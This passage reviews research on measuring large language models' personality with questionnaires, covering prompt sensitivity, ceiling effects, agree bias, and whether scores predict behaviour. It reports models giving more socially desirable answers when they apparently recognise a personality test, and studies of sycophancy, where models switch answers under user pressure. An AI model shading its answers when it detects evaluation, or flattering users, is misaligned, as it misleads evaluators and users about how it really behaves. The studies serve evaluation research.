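The longer questionnaire has 24 items per trait and the shorter one has 10. If rewording shifted each item's score independently, the longer questionnaire's SD would be $\sqrt{10/24}$, or 65%, of the shorter one's. The observed values are 73% for Qwen and 70% for Llama. The comparison is rough because the items differ, but most of the drift seems to come from item scores shifting independently, so it would shrink further on a questionnaire with 300 items. A new answer scale, by contrast, applies to every item at once, which is why it could move ChatGPT's 60-item averages by more than a point.

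Some of the drift may be legitimate, because rewriting an item can change its meaning. One rewrite of "I have a vivid imagination" is about a tendency to daydream and explore possibilities, and a person can have a vivid imagination without daydreaming much.

The researchers propose to avoid the problem by measuring traits from a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They prompt the model to show a trait, to avoid it, and to behave neutrally, and average the activations in each condition. The line from the "avoid" average to the "show" average serves as an axis. A second model rates the written responses at both ends, and the position of the neutral average along the axis determines the final score:

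$$s = s_{\text{avoid}} + c\,(s_{\text{show}} - s_{\text{avoid}})$$

Here $c$ is 0 at the "avoid" end and 1 at the "show" end. If the "avoid" end is rated 10, the "show" end is rated 90, and the neutral average lies 40% of the way from "avoid" to "show", the score is 42.

These scores were much steadier, with SDs between 0.4 and 2.5. But a steady score can still be wrong, and the methods give different scores. Qwen's extraversion is 43 by activations, 48 on the 50-item questionnaire and 67 on the 120-item one. Switching questionnaires alone moved the score by 19 points, almost twice the SD that rewording produced on the 50-item questionnaire. The activation method also needs access to a model's internals, so outside researchers can't use it on closed models such as GPT-5.4.

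### Newer and larger models

The studies of recent frontier models report smaller effects, though they also changed the prompts less. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (September 2026), Shao, Tao and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2. They used seven questionnaires on personality, morality and social attitudes, in English and Chinese, and sent each item as a separate request. They then repeated everything with a reworded prompt that kept the same answer options and rules for answering.

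The scores of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini changed relatively little. Those of other models changed more, in some cases mainly in one of the two languages. The moral values questionnaire was the most sensitive of the seven.

Shao and colleagues used the first prompt in April 2026 and the second in late June, and they acknowledge that model updates in between may explain some of the differences in scores. The result for GPT-5.4 is more convincing because its scores stayed similar despite the new wording and any updates. For the less stable models, we can't tell how much of the shift came from the wording. Repeating the first prompt in June would have separated the effect of the wording from that of updates.

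Missing answers can also change a trait score, even if no rating changes, because the score averages only the items the model answered. For example, a model that rates eight items 4 and two items 2 scores 3.6, but if it stops answering the last two it scores 4.0. The researchers sent an item up to five times if the reply was unusable, and 13% of items still had no answer. DeepSeek V3.2 left 38% unanswered, and Kimi K2 left 34% unanswered in English but only 6% in Chinese.

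Switching languages also changed the scores themselves. The direction of the change varied by trait and its size varied by model, with GPT-5.4 changing the least. The models' profiles still partly carried over between languages, since a classifier trained on answers in one language could often identify the model from its answers in the other, with up to 78% accuracy compared with 11% for guessing.

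Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) make a much stronger claim of stability in *Stable Personas*. They told seven models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play an adult with high, moderate or low levels of ADHD symptoms. They wrote each persona in three ways: as a description, as a paraphrase with the information in another order, and with numerical ratings such as "6 out of 7". After describing a typical workday in character, each model filled in a 12-item symptom questionnaire scored from 0 to 36. The choice of persona explained 92.3% of the variance in these scores, while how it was written explained only 0.5%.

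That percentage depends heavily on how different the personas are. The low persona averaged 1.2 and the high persona 29.0, a gap so large that almost any other difference looks small beside it. The moderate persona averaged 15.1 with numerical ratings, 19.3 with the paraphrase and 21.1 with the original description. The variance of these three averages is 6.3, and the variance of all the moderate persona's scores is 15.9, so how the persona was written accounts for about 40% of the variance in its scores.

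The statistical model also assumes that each way of writing the persona shifts all the scores equally, but the numerical version gave the lowest scores for the moderate persona and the highest for the high one. These opposite shifts partly cancel, and the model treats the rest as unexplained variance. The numerical version's lower scores for the moderate persona may be justified, because only this version describes the symptoms as "mild" and the disruption they cause as minor.

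The questionnaire never changed in this experiment, so the results concern how reliably a model follows a persona description. Without a persona, some models' scores varied much more, even though the prompt stayed the same. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores had an SD of 0.9 over 50 runs, while DeepSeek V3.2's had an SD of 6.3 and ranged from 0 to 17. DeepSeek V3.2 has 685 billion parameters, making it the largest model in the study whose size is public.

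### Which changes matter most?

The table shows the comparable results as the average gap between the trait scores from two versions of a prompt, in points on a five-point scale. All figures are averages over the Big Five, and the ranges cover different models and questionnaires. Where a study reports only standard deviations, the gap is 1.13 times the standard deviation.

| Change | Average gap | Study and models |
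|---|---|---|
| Scale without a menu reversed | 0.5–1.7 | Gupta and colleagues: ChatGPT, Llama 2-Chat |
| Different published prompt | 0.7–1.2 | Gupta and colleagues: ChatGPT, Llama 2-Chat |
| Menu of options reversed | 0.1–1.0 | Gupta and colleagues: ChatGPT, Llama 2-Chat |
| Any two of the 2,500 settings | 0.4 | Huang and colleagues: GPT-3.5 |
| Items reworded | 0.2–0.4 | Ma and colleagues: Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B |
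| Different role-play line added | 0.2–0.3 | Ma and colleagues: Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B |

Changes to the answer scale or the whole template move the scores most, and changes to the wording move them least. The difference would probably be larger if all the studies had used questionnaires of the same length, because the rewording figures come from 10 or 24 items per trait and the scale and template figures come from 60.

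The order of the top rows is less certain. In the TRAIT comparison, reversing the options changed more individual answers than switching templates did. Reversal may affect trait scores less because the reverse-worded items offset part of the change.

Item order is probably among the prompt changes that move large models' scores least, since shuffling changed individual answers less than paraphrasing did in the four largest PERSIST models. Prompt language can't be given a fixed rank because its effect varies so much between models.

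Neither study of the 2026 frontier models reversed a scale or changed the option labels. The evidence that the newest models are steadier therefore comes from prompt changes that had the smallest effects in older models. Sending GPT-5.4 the bare scale in both directions would take 600 short requests and would show whether the largest effect in the table has disappeared.

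## Can low variation be a by-product of extreme or uniform answers?

Low variation can partly be a by-product of extreme or uniform answers. Models sometimes answer at the end of the scale, where there is little room to vary, and sometimes give the same answer regardless of the item. Larger and tuned models tend to score closer to the ends, so some of their apparent consistency may come from the scale, but this explanation doesn't fit all of the evidence.

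### How the end of a scale limits variation

Every score $x$ on a scale from 1 to 5 satisfies $(5-x)(x-1) \ge 0$. Averaging this over all prompt variants and rearranging gives an upper limit for the standard deviation of scores with mean $m$:

$$\text{SD} \le \sqrt{(5-m)(m-1)}$$

On a 1-to-5 scale, the largest possible standard deviation is 2.0 when the mean is 3, but only 0.87 when the mean is 4.8. Scores reach this maximum only if they are all 1s and 5s.

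Psychologists call the loss of variation near the top of a scale a ceiling effect. Suppose a model's leaning on an item is a number that shifts with the prompt, and the model gives the nearest available rating, so anything above 5 becomes a 5. If the leaning averages 3 with an SD of 1, the ratings also have an SD of about 1. If it averages 6 with the same SD, 93% of the ratings are 5s and their SD is only 0.29. The second set of ratings looks more than three times as consistent, even though the prompt affects both leanings equally.

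A simple correction is to divide the SD by its limit. In this example it works well, giving 50% of the possible spread in the first case and 53% in the second. The correction can also reverse a ranking. Say one model's extraversion score averages 3.2 across prompt variants with an SD of 0.5, and another's averages 4.8 with an SD of 0.3. The second model looks steadier, but the limits are 1.99 and 0.87, so the first model uses 25% of its possible spread and the second uses 34%. (These have to be trait scores. A single item answered in whole numbers can't average 4.8 with an SD below 0.4, because the tightest way to get that average is four 5s for every 4.)

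The corrected figure shows that a low SD near the end of the scale is weak evidence of stability, but it doesn't prove that the second model is less stable. That model's scores do move less, and a user who compares scores will notice the 0.3 and not the 34%. The correction also doesn't explain why the mean is high. It is unreliable at the very edge of the scale, where a model that answers 5 in 99 runs and 4 in one run uses 50% of its possible spread, the same share as a model whose ratings range over the whole scale. Comparing models only on items that both rate near the middle is safer.

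### Larger and tuned models score closer to the ends

In the PERSIST data, larger models scored higher on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness (p = 0.001) and lower on neuroticism and the three dark traits (p < 0.001). As size increased, the scores moved beyond the range typical of people and the answers varied less. Tosato and colleagues suggest that ceiling effects, "rather than genuine behavioral stability", may explain some of the reduction in variation. They didn't test this, but an analyst could do so by keeping only the items that models of all sizes rate near 3 and checking whether question-level SD still falls with size.

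Serapio-García and colleagues also found more desirable scores in several tuned models. But a ceiling effect can't explain the high alphas of tuned models, because alpha depends on differences between simulated response profiles, and a ceiling effect would shrink those differences.

Han and colleagues write that, across the six pairs of base and tuned models, the tuned versions scored about 1.5 SDs higher on openness, half an SD higher on agreeableness and 1 SD lower on neuroticism. The directions match their chart of average scores, but the sizes are doubtful because they seem to come from a logistic regression that predicts whether a model is tuned from its trait scores. Its coefficients (1.48, 0.74 and −1.20) are changes in the log odds of being tuned for each SD increase in the trait, not differences between the average scores of tuned and base models.

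If a ceiling effect alone explained the lower variation, variation should have fallen most on the traits whose averages moved furthest towards the ends of the scale. Openness and neuroticism fit this pattern, but the other three traits don't. Variation fell significantly for extraversion and conscientiousness, even though the regression found no significant difference between base and tuned models on those traits. The regression did find a significant difference for agreeableness, but variation on that trait didn't fall significantly. Because the regression holds the other traits constant, the averages for extraversion and conscientiousness may still have moved somewhat. Still, something other than a ceiling effect probably reduced the variation on those two traits.

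More recent models show the same mixture. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* reports BFI scores with SDs for three OpenAI models, each measured 20 times. The SDs measure variation across repeated runs, not across prompt variants, but the same limit applies to them.

| Model | Trait | Mean | SD | Share of possible spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
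| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Openness | 4.58 | 0.12 | 10% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Extraversion | 3.78 | 0.11 | 6% |
| GPT-4o | Openness | 4.68 | 0.25 | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Extraversion | 3.15 | 0.28 | 14% |
| GPT-5 | Openness | 4.69 | 0.17 | 16% |
| GPT-5 | Extraversion | 3.10 | 0.37 | 19% |

GPT-5's extraversion score varied more than twice as much as its openness score, but most of the gap disappears after the correction. Its steadiness on openness may owe a lot to the ceiling. For GPT-4o, the two SDs are nearly equal even though openness had only about half as much room to vary. The ceiling also can't explain why GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest of the three, was the steadiest on both traits, since all three models have similar openness scores. (GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning and the other two at a temperature of 0.7, so the comparison between models is loose.)

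### The same answer to every item

If half the items are reverse-worded, a model that answers 4 to every item gets a trait score of 3, because half its answers count as 4 and the other half as 2. Any other constant answer also gives 3. The score looks moderate and stays the same across prompts, as long as the model gives every item the same answer under each prompt.

Song, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?*, found uniform or nearly uniform answers in base models. They gave about 1,000 Big Five items to five models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters and took the most probable option as the answer. When the options were not labelled with letters, four of the five models chose "very accurate" for every item. The fifth, GPT-NeoX 20B, chose "very inaccurate" for 99.8% of them.

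The resulting trait scores don't look strange. All four models that always chose "very accurate" scored 3.38 for openness and 3.28 for extraversion, close to the human averages of 3.44 and 3.41. The only visible clue is the spread of the item scores within a trait, which was close to 2 because every item scored either 5 or 1. The human figure is about 1. Even this clue was missing when OPT 30B, given lettered options, chose "moderately inaccurate" for 93% of the items, because that answer scores as 2 or 4 and gives a spread close to the human one.

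These models would also pass a standard test of prompt sensitivity. When Song and colleagues reversed or shuffled the options, the four models still chose "very accurate" every time. Each model's preferred option also stayed the same when the researchers left the statement blank, so its answers were consistent because the item didn't affect them.

To remove the built-in preference, the team divided each option's probability by its probability when the statement was blank. The items could then affect the answers, and the models chose a wider range of options, but their scores were no longer consistent when the options were reversed.

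Instruction tuning makes uniform answering rarer but doesn't eliminate it. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) gave the IPIP-NEO to 56 tuned models, and five of them returned the same number for all 300 items. Four of the five have 1 to 8 billion parameters, but the fifth, TildeOpen, has 30 billion.

Some clinical questionnaires include a check for this problem. The Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory has a scale that detects indiscriminate "true" answers, and it flagged the tuned Falcon 7B, which agreed with nearly every item. Vasiliuk and colleagues excluded that profile as invalid. The BFI and the IPIP-NEO have no such scale, so researchers have to check for uniform answers themselves.

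### Agreeing with an item and its opposite

Most tuned models respond to the content of the items, but many also lean towards one end of the scale regardless of content. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, using a 50-item Big Five questionnaire. Their "agree bias" is the average score on ordinary items minus the average score on reverse-worded items, whose ratings are first flipped so that 5 becomes 1. A respondent who rates "I am extraverted" 5 and "I am introverted" 1 has a bias of 0, and one who rates both 5 has a bias of 4.

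In a sample of just over a million people, the average bias was close to 0. It was about 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2-Chat 70B, which is very unusual for a person (p < 0.005). GPT-4's bias was 0.6, higher than that of 89% of the people, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

A model can give contradictory answers and still repeat them exactly. Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a different questionnaire, the BFI-2. Without an assigned character, the models gave the same answer to most items every time, even at a temperature of 1. With assigned characters, alpha was at least 0.70 for all three models, but the answers didn't fit the five-factor structure found in human answers.

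Meyer and colleagues use a formula that separates a model's leaning on the trait, $\theta$, from its bias towards high numbers, $b$. The average answer is $\theta + b$ on ordinary items and $6 - \theta + b$ on reverse-worded ones. (On this definition, the agree bias is $2b$.) A model with $\theta = 3.5$ and $b = 0.75$, which corresponds to the agree bias of GPT-3.5, scores 4.25 on a questionnaire with only ordinary items. It scores 2.75 after reverse-scoring on one with only reverse-worded items, and 3.5 on a balanced one. Each score could stay the same from run to run, even though the three scores would describe different personalities.

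Across respondents, a trait moves the two averages in opposite directions and a bias moves them in the same direction. Meyer's team therefore calculated the bias's share of the variance as $(1+\rho)/2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two averages. For neuroticism, $\rho$ was −0.82 among 20,993 people and +0.68 among the models, so bias accounts for 9% of the variance between people and 84% of the variance between models. Across all five traits, bias accounts for 9–16% of the variance for people and 81–90% for models.

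These percentages describe differences between models, not how much one model's scores change with the prompt. They also depend on how much the models differ on the trait. If training had given every model nearly the same profile, even a small bias could account for most of the remaining differences. But the biases aren't small. The 10 closed models, which included versions of Claude and GPT-5.4, were less biased than the 46 open ones but still more biased than the average of the human sample.

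Among the open models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, the larger ones had only slightly weaker bias. The correlation between size and bias strength was between −0.14 and −0.25, depending on the trait, and was never significant. Meyer and colleagues also report that each model's bias is stable in direction and strength, especially within one questionnaire. A bias like this keeps a score steady but gives no information about the trait.

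Uniform answers can also produce a high alpha. Meyer's team treated each model as one respondent and compared 29 scales and tasks, which covered risk-taking as well as the Big Five. The models' alphas were between 0.85 and 0.96 on scales with few or no reverse-worded items, but the average correlation between items was close to zero on balanced scales. As the share of reversed items rose, the average correlation between items fell, and this relationship was stronger for models (r = −0.95) than for people (r = −0.41).

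### Desirable answers when the prompt looks like a test

Meyer and colleagues found that their models' trait estimates clustered near the middle of the scale, which seems to conflict with the extreme scores of the large models in Tosato's PERSIST study. One reason may be that half of Meyer's open models have no more than 7.5 billion parameters. Another may be that Meyer's team presented each item in a new conversation, while Tosato's team mostly kept the earlier items in the prompt.

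The number of items in a prompt can greatly change a model's scores. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches of different sizes, starting a new session for each batch. With one item per batch, GPT-4's trait scores were between 2.87 and 3.64. With 20 per batch, its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02 and its other four scores rose by 0.73 to 0.96 points. The average shift was 0.82 points, or 1.20 times the standard deviation of human scores.

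The table shows the average shift between one and ten items per batch.

| Model | Shift in points | Shift in human SDs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 1.06 |

Salecha and colleagues conclude that larger and more recent models are more biased, but their evidence is better for recency than for size. Llama 3 shifted more than five times as much as Llama 2, with the same parameter count. The evidence for size comes mainly from Claude 3, where Opus shifted about twice as much as the less capable Haiku, but Anthropic hasn't published the size of either model.

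The researchers attribute the shift to models inferring that they are taking a personality test. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could name the source of five random items over 90% of the time, compared with 55% for PaLM 2 and 45% for GPT-3.5. Even with only one item in the prompt, telling GPT-4 that it was filling in a Big Five survey made its answers more desirable, by about as much as asking five items at once. But recognition doesn't fully predict the shift, since GPT-3.5 shifted more than PaLM 2 despite naming the source less often. Models may also give more desirable answers in a batch because they keep their answers consistent with each other, which doesn't require inferring that they are being tested.

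The shift stayed about as large when the team paraphrased the items, shuffled them or changed the temperature. Reversing the wording of every item reduced GPT-4's shift from 0.81 to 0.38 points, so a tendency to agree explains at most part of it. GPT-4's profile would therefore look fairly steady in a study that varied only the wording or order, even though changing the batch size shifts it more than rewording usually does.

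This shift in GPT-4's averages lowered the maximum possible SD only modestly, by between 7% (extraversion) and 25% (agreeableness). A trait score of about 4 still allows wide variation. The scale's ceiling matters more for single items, which can average 4.9 when the trait score is 4.2, and the main PERSIST result uses question-level SD.

Newer models still have mostly desirable profiles. On the BFI, GPT-5 averaged 4.27 for agreeableness (compared with 3.66 for people), 4.69 for conscientiousness (3.55) and 2.11 for neuroticism (3.04). Extraversion, also a desirable trait, was slightly below the human average at 3.10. These measurements didn't compare batch sizes and can't show whether the profile depends on recognising a test.

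### Could the desirable profile be real?

Developers train models to be helpful, polite and even-tempered. If a model then gives agreeable answers under every prompt, the score may be correct. Similarly, if a person strongly agrees that they would return a lost wallet, however the question is worded, their answer is no less reliable for being at the end of the scale.

This defence works against the objection that models answer uniformly. To score high on agreeableness in a balanced questionnaire, a model has to agree with "trust others" and disagree with "yell at people", so its answers have to depend on the content of the items. Meyer and colleagues' formula counts desirable answers towards the trait, not towards the bias.

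The batch-size result is harder to reconcile with this explanation. If training had made GPT-4 agreeable in general, the profile should also appear when the prompt contains one item, but the single-item scores were close to the middle. *The Personality Trap* (2026) argues from such evidence that questionnaires partly measure socially desirable responding rather than stable traits. Alternatively, a chatbot may choose the neutral option for a single question about its feelings because it answers as an AI without feelings, which would hide a profile that appears in longer batches. Salecha's team has published the models' answers, so anyone can check whether the single-item answers are mostly 3s.

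Even a real profile can be easier to shift than its scores suggest. In the example with leanings above 5, a model at 5.5 and a model at 7 both give mostly 5s, but a smaller push from the prompt would lower the first model's answers to 4. Test designers usually address this by adding items that are harder to agree with. For example, "I would help a stranger even if it cost me a day's work" would separate degrees of agreeableness that "is helpful and unselfish with others" can't.

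## Do more consistent scores predict behaviour better?

The evidence so far mostly suggests that more consistent scores don't predict behaviour better. In several studies, questionnaire scores were very consistent but predicted the models' behaviour poorly. Larger models' scores predict behaviour better in some comparisons but not in others, and tuning can make answers more consistent without making them more accurate.

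Consistency alone can't settle the matter. As Serapio-García and colleagues point out, a model's answers about agreeableness can be reliable even if it doesn't behave agreeably in other tasks. To find out whether it does, researchers need a criterion, meaning a measure of behaviour that is separate from the questionnaire. The standard formula for the effect of reliability is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{behaviour}}}$$

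where each $R$ is the reliability of one of the two measures. Suppose the true correlation is 0.40 and the behavioural measure has a reliability of 0.60. Raising the questionnaire's reliability from 0.70 to 0.95 then raises the expected correlation only from 0.26 to 0.30. If the true correlation is 0, it stays at 0 however reliable the questionnaire is.

### Twelve tuned models and four tasks

Han and colleagues compared trait scores with behaviour in the six small tuned models from their base-model comparison and six larger ones: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 405B, Qwen2.5 72B, Qwen3 235B, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. They adapted four tasks from psychology:

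- Risk-taking: the model decides how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over. Good cards earn points, but a bad card costs points and ends the game.
- Social bias: the model assigns words such as "peace" and "violence" to one of two social groups, for example Black and White.
- Honesty: the model answers a factual question, rates its confidence, and later rates its confidence in the same answer again. This gives two measures, overconfidence and the inconsistency between the ratings.
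- Sycophancy: the model answers yes or no to a moral dilemma, then sees it again with a user arguing for the opposite answer. Switching sides counts as sycophancy.

For each model, the researchers tested whether its Big Five and self-regulation scores were associated with its behaviour, and whether the direction matched findings in people, such as extraverts' tendency to take more risks. About 24% of the associations were significant, and 52% of those matched the direction found in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

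If scores and behaviour were unrelated, only about 5% of the associations should have been significant at the usual threshold. Instead, 24% were, possibly because models have real links between traits and behaviour that differ from the human ones, or because the runs were less independent than the tests assumed. The links also varied across models. Higher agreeableness went with more sycophancy in the large models, as it does in people, but with less in the small ones (p < 0.01 for both).

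The share of associations that ran in the same direction as in humans, whether significant or not, was 43–50% for the smaller Llama and Qwen models, 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3 235B. Only Qwen3 235B was clearly above chance. These percentages fit a total of 28 associations per model, which would mean 18 matches for Claude and 23 for Qwen3. Coin flips would produce 18 or more matches about 9% of the time, and 23 or more less than 0.1% of the time. Those odds assume that the associations are independent, which they aren't, because they share the same questionnaire answers. Agreement may be better in some of the larger models, but counting directions gives a tiny effect as much weight as a strong one.

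### Could this design have found a link?

Each of these tests compares a model only with itself, over 27 runs with different system prompts, temperatures and random seeds. Tuned models' trait scores vary little between such runs, and a narrow range of scores weakens a correlation. If $r$ is the correlation over the full range and $u$ is the restricted standard deviation divided by the full one, the correlation becomes

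$$r' = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}$$

If $r = 0.40$ and the spread shrinks to 30% of the original, $r'$ is only 0.13. A simple correlation over 27 runs has to reach about 0.38 to be significant, so the chance of detecting this link would fall from about 55% to 10%. This is an inference from the design. Nobody has shown that it happened here, although Han and colleagues mark some combinations in a chart as possibly having too little variation.

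A restricted range can't easily explain why the smaller models did no better than chance, because it shrinks a correlation without reversing its sign. A correlation reduced to 0.13 would still show the right sign about 74% of the time with 27 runs. But if the correlation was only 0.20 before the range was restricted, it would show the right sign about 62% of the time, which is hard to tell apart from 50% with 28 associations.

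Running the questionnaire and the card game in separate sessions may be a bigger problem. Suppose a model rates itself 4 on an item in one run and 5 in the next because of random sampling. That difference has no effect on the game, which takes place in a new conversation. System prompt and temperature could affect both the questionnaire and the game, but the analysis gives each prompt and temperature its own baseline, which removes much of their effect. Even a model whose personality guided its behaviour might therefore show almost no association between its scores and how it plays, because its personality would be the same in every run and the remaining differences would be mostly noise.

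### Asking about the behaviour itself

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by largely the same team, addressed part of this problem. The study gave 11 models a questionnaire and a task in the same conversation, so each model's own ratings were still in the prompt when it did the task. It compared the Big Five with items based on the Theory of Planned Behaviour, which ask about one specific behaviour, including the model's attitude towards it and intention to do it. An intention item might be "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully", while a trait item might only ask whether the model is cautious. In people, intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47, while broad traits rarely correlate with it above 0.20.

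Big Five scores predicted behaviour no better than chance. Of 88 correlations, 3 were significant, when about 4 would be expected by chance, and only one of the 3 was in the expected direction. If every true correlation were 0.20, about 27 of the 88 should have been significant with 54 runs per test.

The behaviour-specific items predicted behaviour much better. On average, stated intentions correlated with behaviour at 0.47 for sycophancy and 0.22 for risk-taking, and attitudes correlated with behaviour at 0.67 for honesty. For social bias, the correlation with intentions was −0.59, so runs in which a model stated a stronger intention to avoid bias tended to show more bias. Kocielnik and colleagues expected this reversal from research on people who try to suppress their biases.

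Some of this success probably comes from the prompt. The questionnaires presented two opposite policies for each task, such as avoiding losses or seeking gains, and models tended to adopt whichever policy they had just evaluated. Presenting opposite policies would also have spread out the ratings on these items, an advantage that general personality items probably lacked.

When the questionnaire and the task were in separate conversations, the link between self-reports and behaviour largely disappeared for sycophancy but remained for social bias. Giving the models personas made their self-reports more consistent between conversations, but their behaviour still didn't match those reports.

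In the same-conversation test, the average correlation had no obvious relationship to model size. It was 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku, 0.72 for Qwen3 235B and 0.38 for Llama 3.3 70B. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the better models in the earlier study, averaged −0.53.

### Comparing one model with another

People who use a questionnaire to choose between chatbots need to know whether models with different scores behave differently. Comparing models also avoids the narrow range of scores within a single model.

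*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compares models' questionnaire scores with their behaviour, using items written for chatbots. The 300 items cover tendencies such as refusing ambiguous requests and adding disclaimers, and each model answered every item 30 times. The items formed five scales with alphas between 0.93 and 0.97, calculated across models, and the scores were almost the same from run to run. The models also replied to 20 everyday requests, and 151 people rated a sample of the replies.

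The average correlation between models' self-descriptions and human ratings was 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18. The ratings were noisy but reliable enough to allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78. Raters agreed most about how guarded a model was, yet self-reported guardedness correlated with their ratings at −0.14. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

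Verbosity had the highest correlation, 0.40, but it barely predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12). With 25 models, a correlation of 0.40 is only borderline significant, so the study could have missed a modest link for one scale. A high average correlation across all five scales is much less likely.

Even the models' self-descriptions depended on the question format. Contreras measured the same tendencies with ratings and with multiple-choice scenarios. Each rating scale was highly consistent, but the models' order on the ratings was unrelated to their order on the scenarios (an average correlation of −0.07).

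Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, tested the Big Five and a 40-item values questionnaire. They used 104 real queries with five candidate responses each, rather than having models write replies. Earlier ratings by people had linked many of these responses to particular traits and values. The researchers calculated the probability each model assigned to each response, ranked the traits by these probabilities, and correlated this ranking with the one from the questionnaire. They did the same for values.

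The table shows this correlation as "match". "Consistency" is the share of the variation in item scores that depends on which trait or value the item measures. It is high when items for the same trait get similar scores and different traits get different ones. (The Big Five figure for GPT-OSS 20B follows from the reported average.)

| Model | Big Five: consistency | Big Five: match | Values: consistency | Values: match |
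|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.79 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.52 | −0.50 | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.62 | −0.50 | 0.34 | −0.08 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.32 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.52 |

On the Big Five, the scores of more consistent models don't match their responses any better. The correlation between the two columns is about −0.2 for the Big Five and about 0.5 for values, but with eight models neither is significant. The larger model in each of the four families has the better match on values, though only by 0.01 in GPT-OSS. On the Big Five, the larger model has the better match in two of the four families. The Big Five rankings also contain only five traits, so even a correlation of 0.90 between two of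 them isn't significant.

The team also compared four base models with their tuned versions. Tuning raised the consistency of the values questionnaire in all four pairs, from 0.42 to 0.61 on average, but had no steady effect on the consistency of the Big Five questionnaire. Questionnaire scores for socially desirable traits and values rose in 11 of 12 comparisons, while scores based on response probabilities rose in seven and fell in five. Tuning changed the models' responses, but not in the same way as it changed their questionnaire answers.

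In another experiment, the researchers deliberately lowered consistency by rewriting the items so that the trait was less obvious. For example, they replaced "is talkative" with "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". Consistency on the Big Five fell from 0.49 to 0.24, but the average match with the response probabilities improved. At least some of the original consistency therefore did not help predict responses.

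The probability a model assigns to a ready-made response is an imperfect measure of its behaviour, because the model might never write that response itself. The measure is also noisy, since responses linked to the same trait scored no more alike than randomly grouped responses. This noise would weaken the match between scores and behaviour for any questionnaire. The responses do relate to what the questionnaires measure, though, because people's questionnaire scores predicted which responses they identified with.

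### Changing the personality on purpose

If a trait score reflects something that guides behaviour, a prompt that changes the score should also change the behaviour. Han and colleagues tested this with personas such as "You are a character who is agreeable, supportive, compassionate". They used logistic regression to predict whether the prompt had included the persona, based on the model's scores or behaviour.

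Self-reported agreeableness strongly predicted whether the persona was present. An increase of one standard deviation in the score multiplied the odds by about 52 (coefficient 3.95). For sycophancy, the multiplier was 1.03 (coefficient 0.03). Across three wordings of the persona, the sycophancy coefficients ranged from −0.05 to 0.32, and only one was significant. Similarly, a disciplined, goal-oriented persona raised self-reported self-regulation but had no detectable effect on risk-taking.

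The effect on self-reports isn't surprising, because the persona prompt practically contains the answers to the agreeableness items. It is less clear that the persona should have affected the sycophancy task, because a compassionate character might hold firm on a moral dilemma out of care for the people involved.

Serapio-García and colleagues had more success with a writing task. They prompted models to show a trait at one of nine levels, described with a set of 104 adjectives, and report that the requested personality also influenced the social media posts the models wrote. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because a post can describe a character's mood and friends, which is much closer to filling in a questionnaire than answering yes or no to a dilemma is.

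Success in shaping a persona isn't evidence about a model's default profile, because the prompt influences both the model's questionnaire answers and its writing. A model told to be very outgoing will agree that it "is talkative" and will also write about parties, so its questionnaire score correlates with its posts. Without the prompt, this shared cause is gone, and the default score may have no connection to what the model writes.

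Shaping also spreads the scores out, and the formula for restricted range also applies when the range widens. If the prompts make scores four times as spread out, a default correlation of 0.10 between a score and a behaviour rises to 0.37, even though a one-point difference in the score still goes with the same difference in behaviour.

Training can change behaviour more deeply than a persona prompt. In *More Than Just Style*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train four instruction-tuned models with 3 to 8 billion parameters towards either "Thinking" (logic and consistency) or "Feeling" (personal values and concern for others), two opposite preferences in the Myers-Briggs personality test. Both kinds of training changed questionnaire answers and choices in practical tasks, while scores on tests of general ability mostly stayed about the same. When Llama 3.2 3B acted as a film recommender,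 the Feeling version asked for more information in 74.8% of its replies, compared with 5.9% for the Thinking version.

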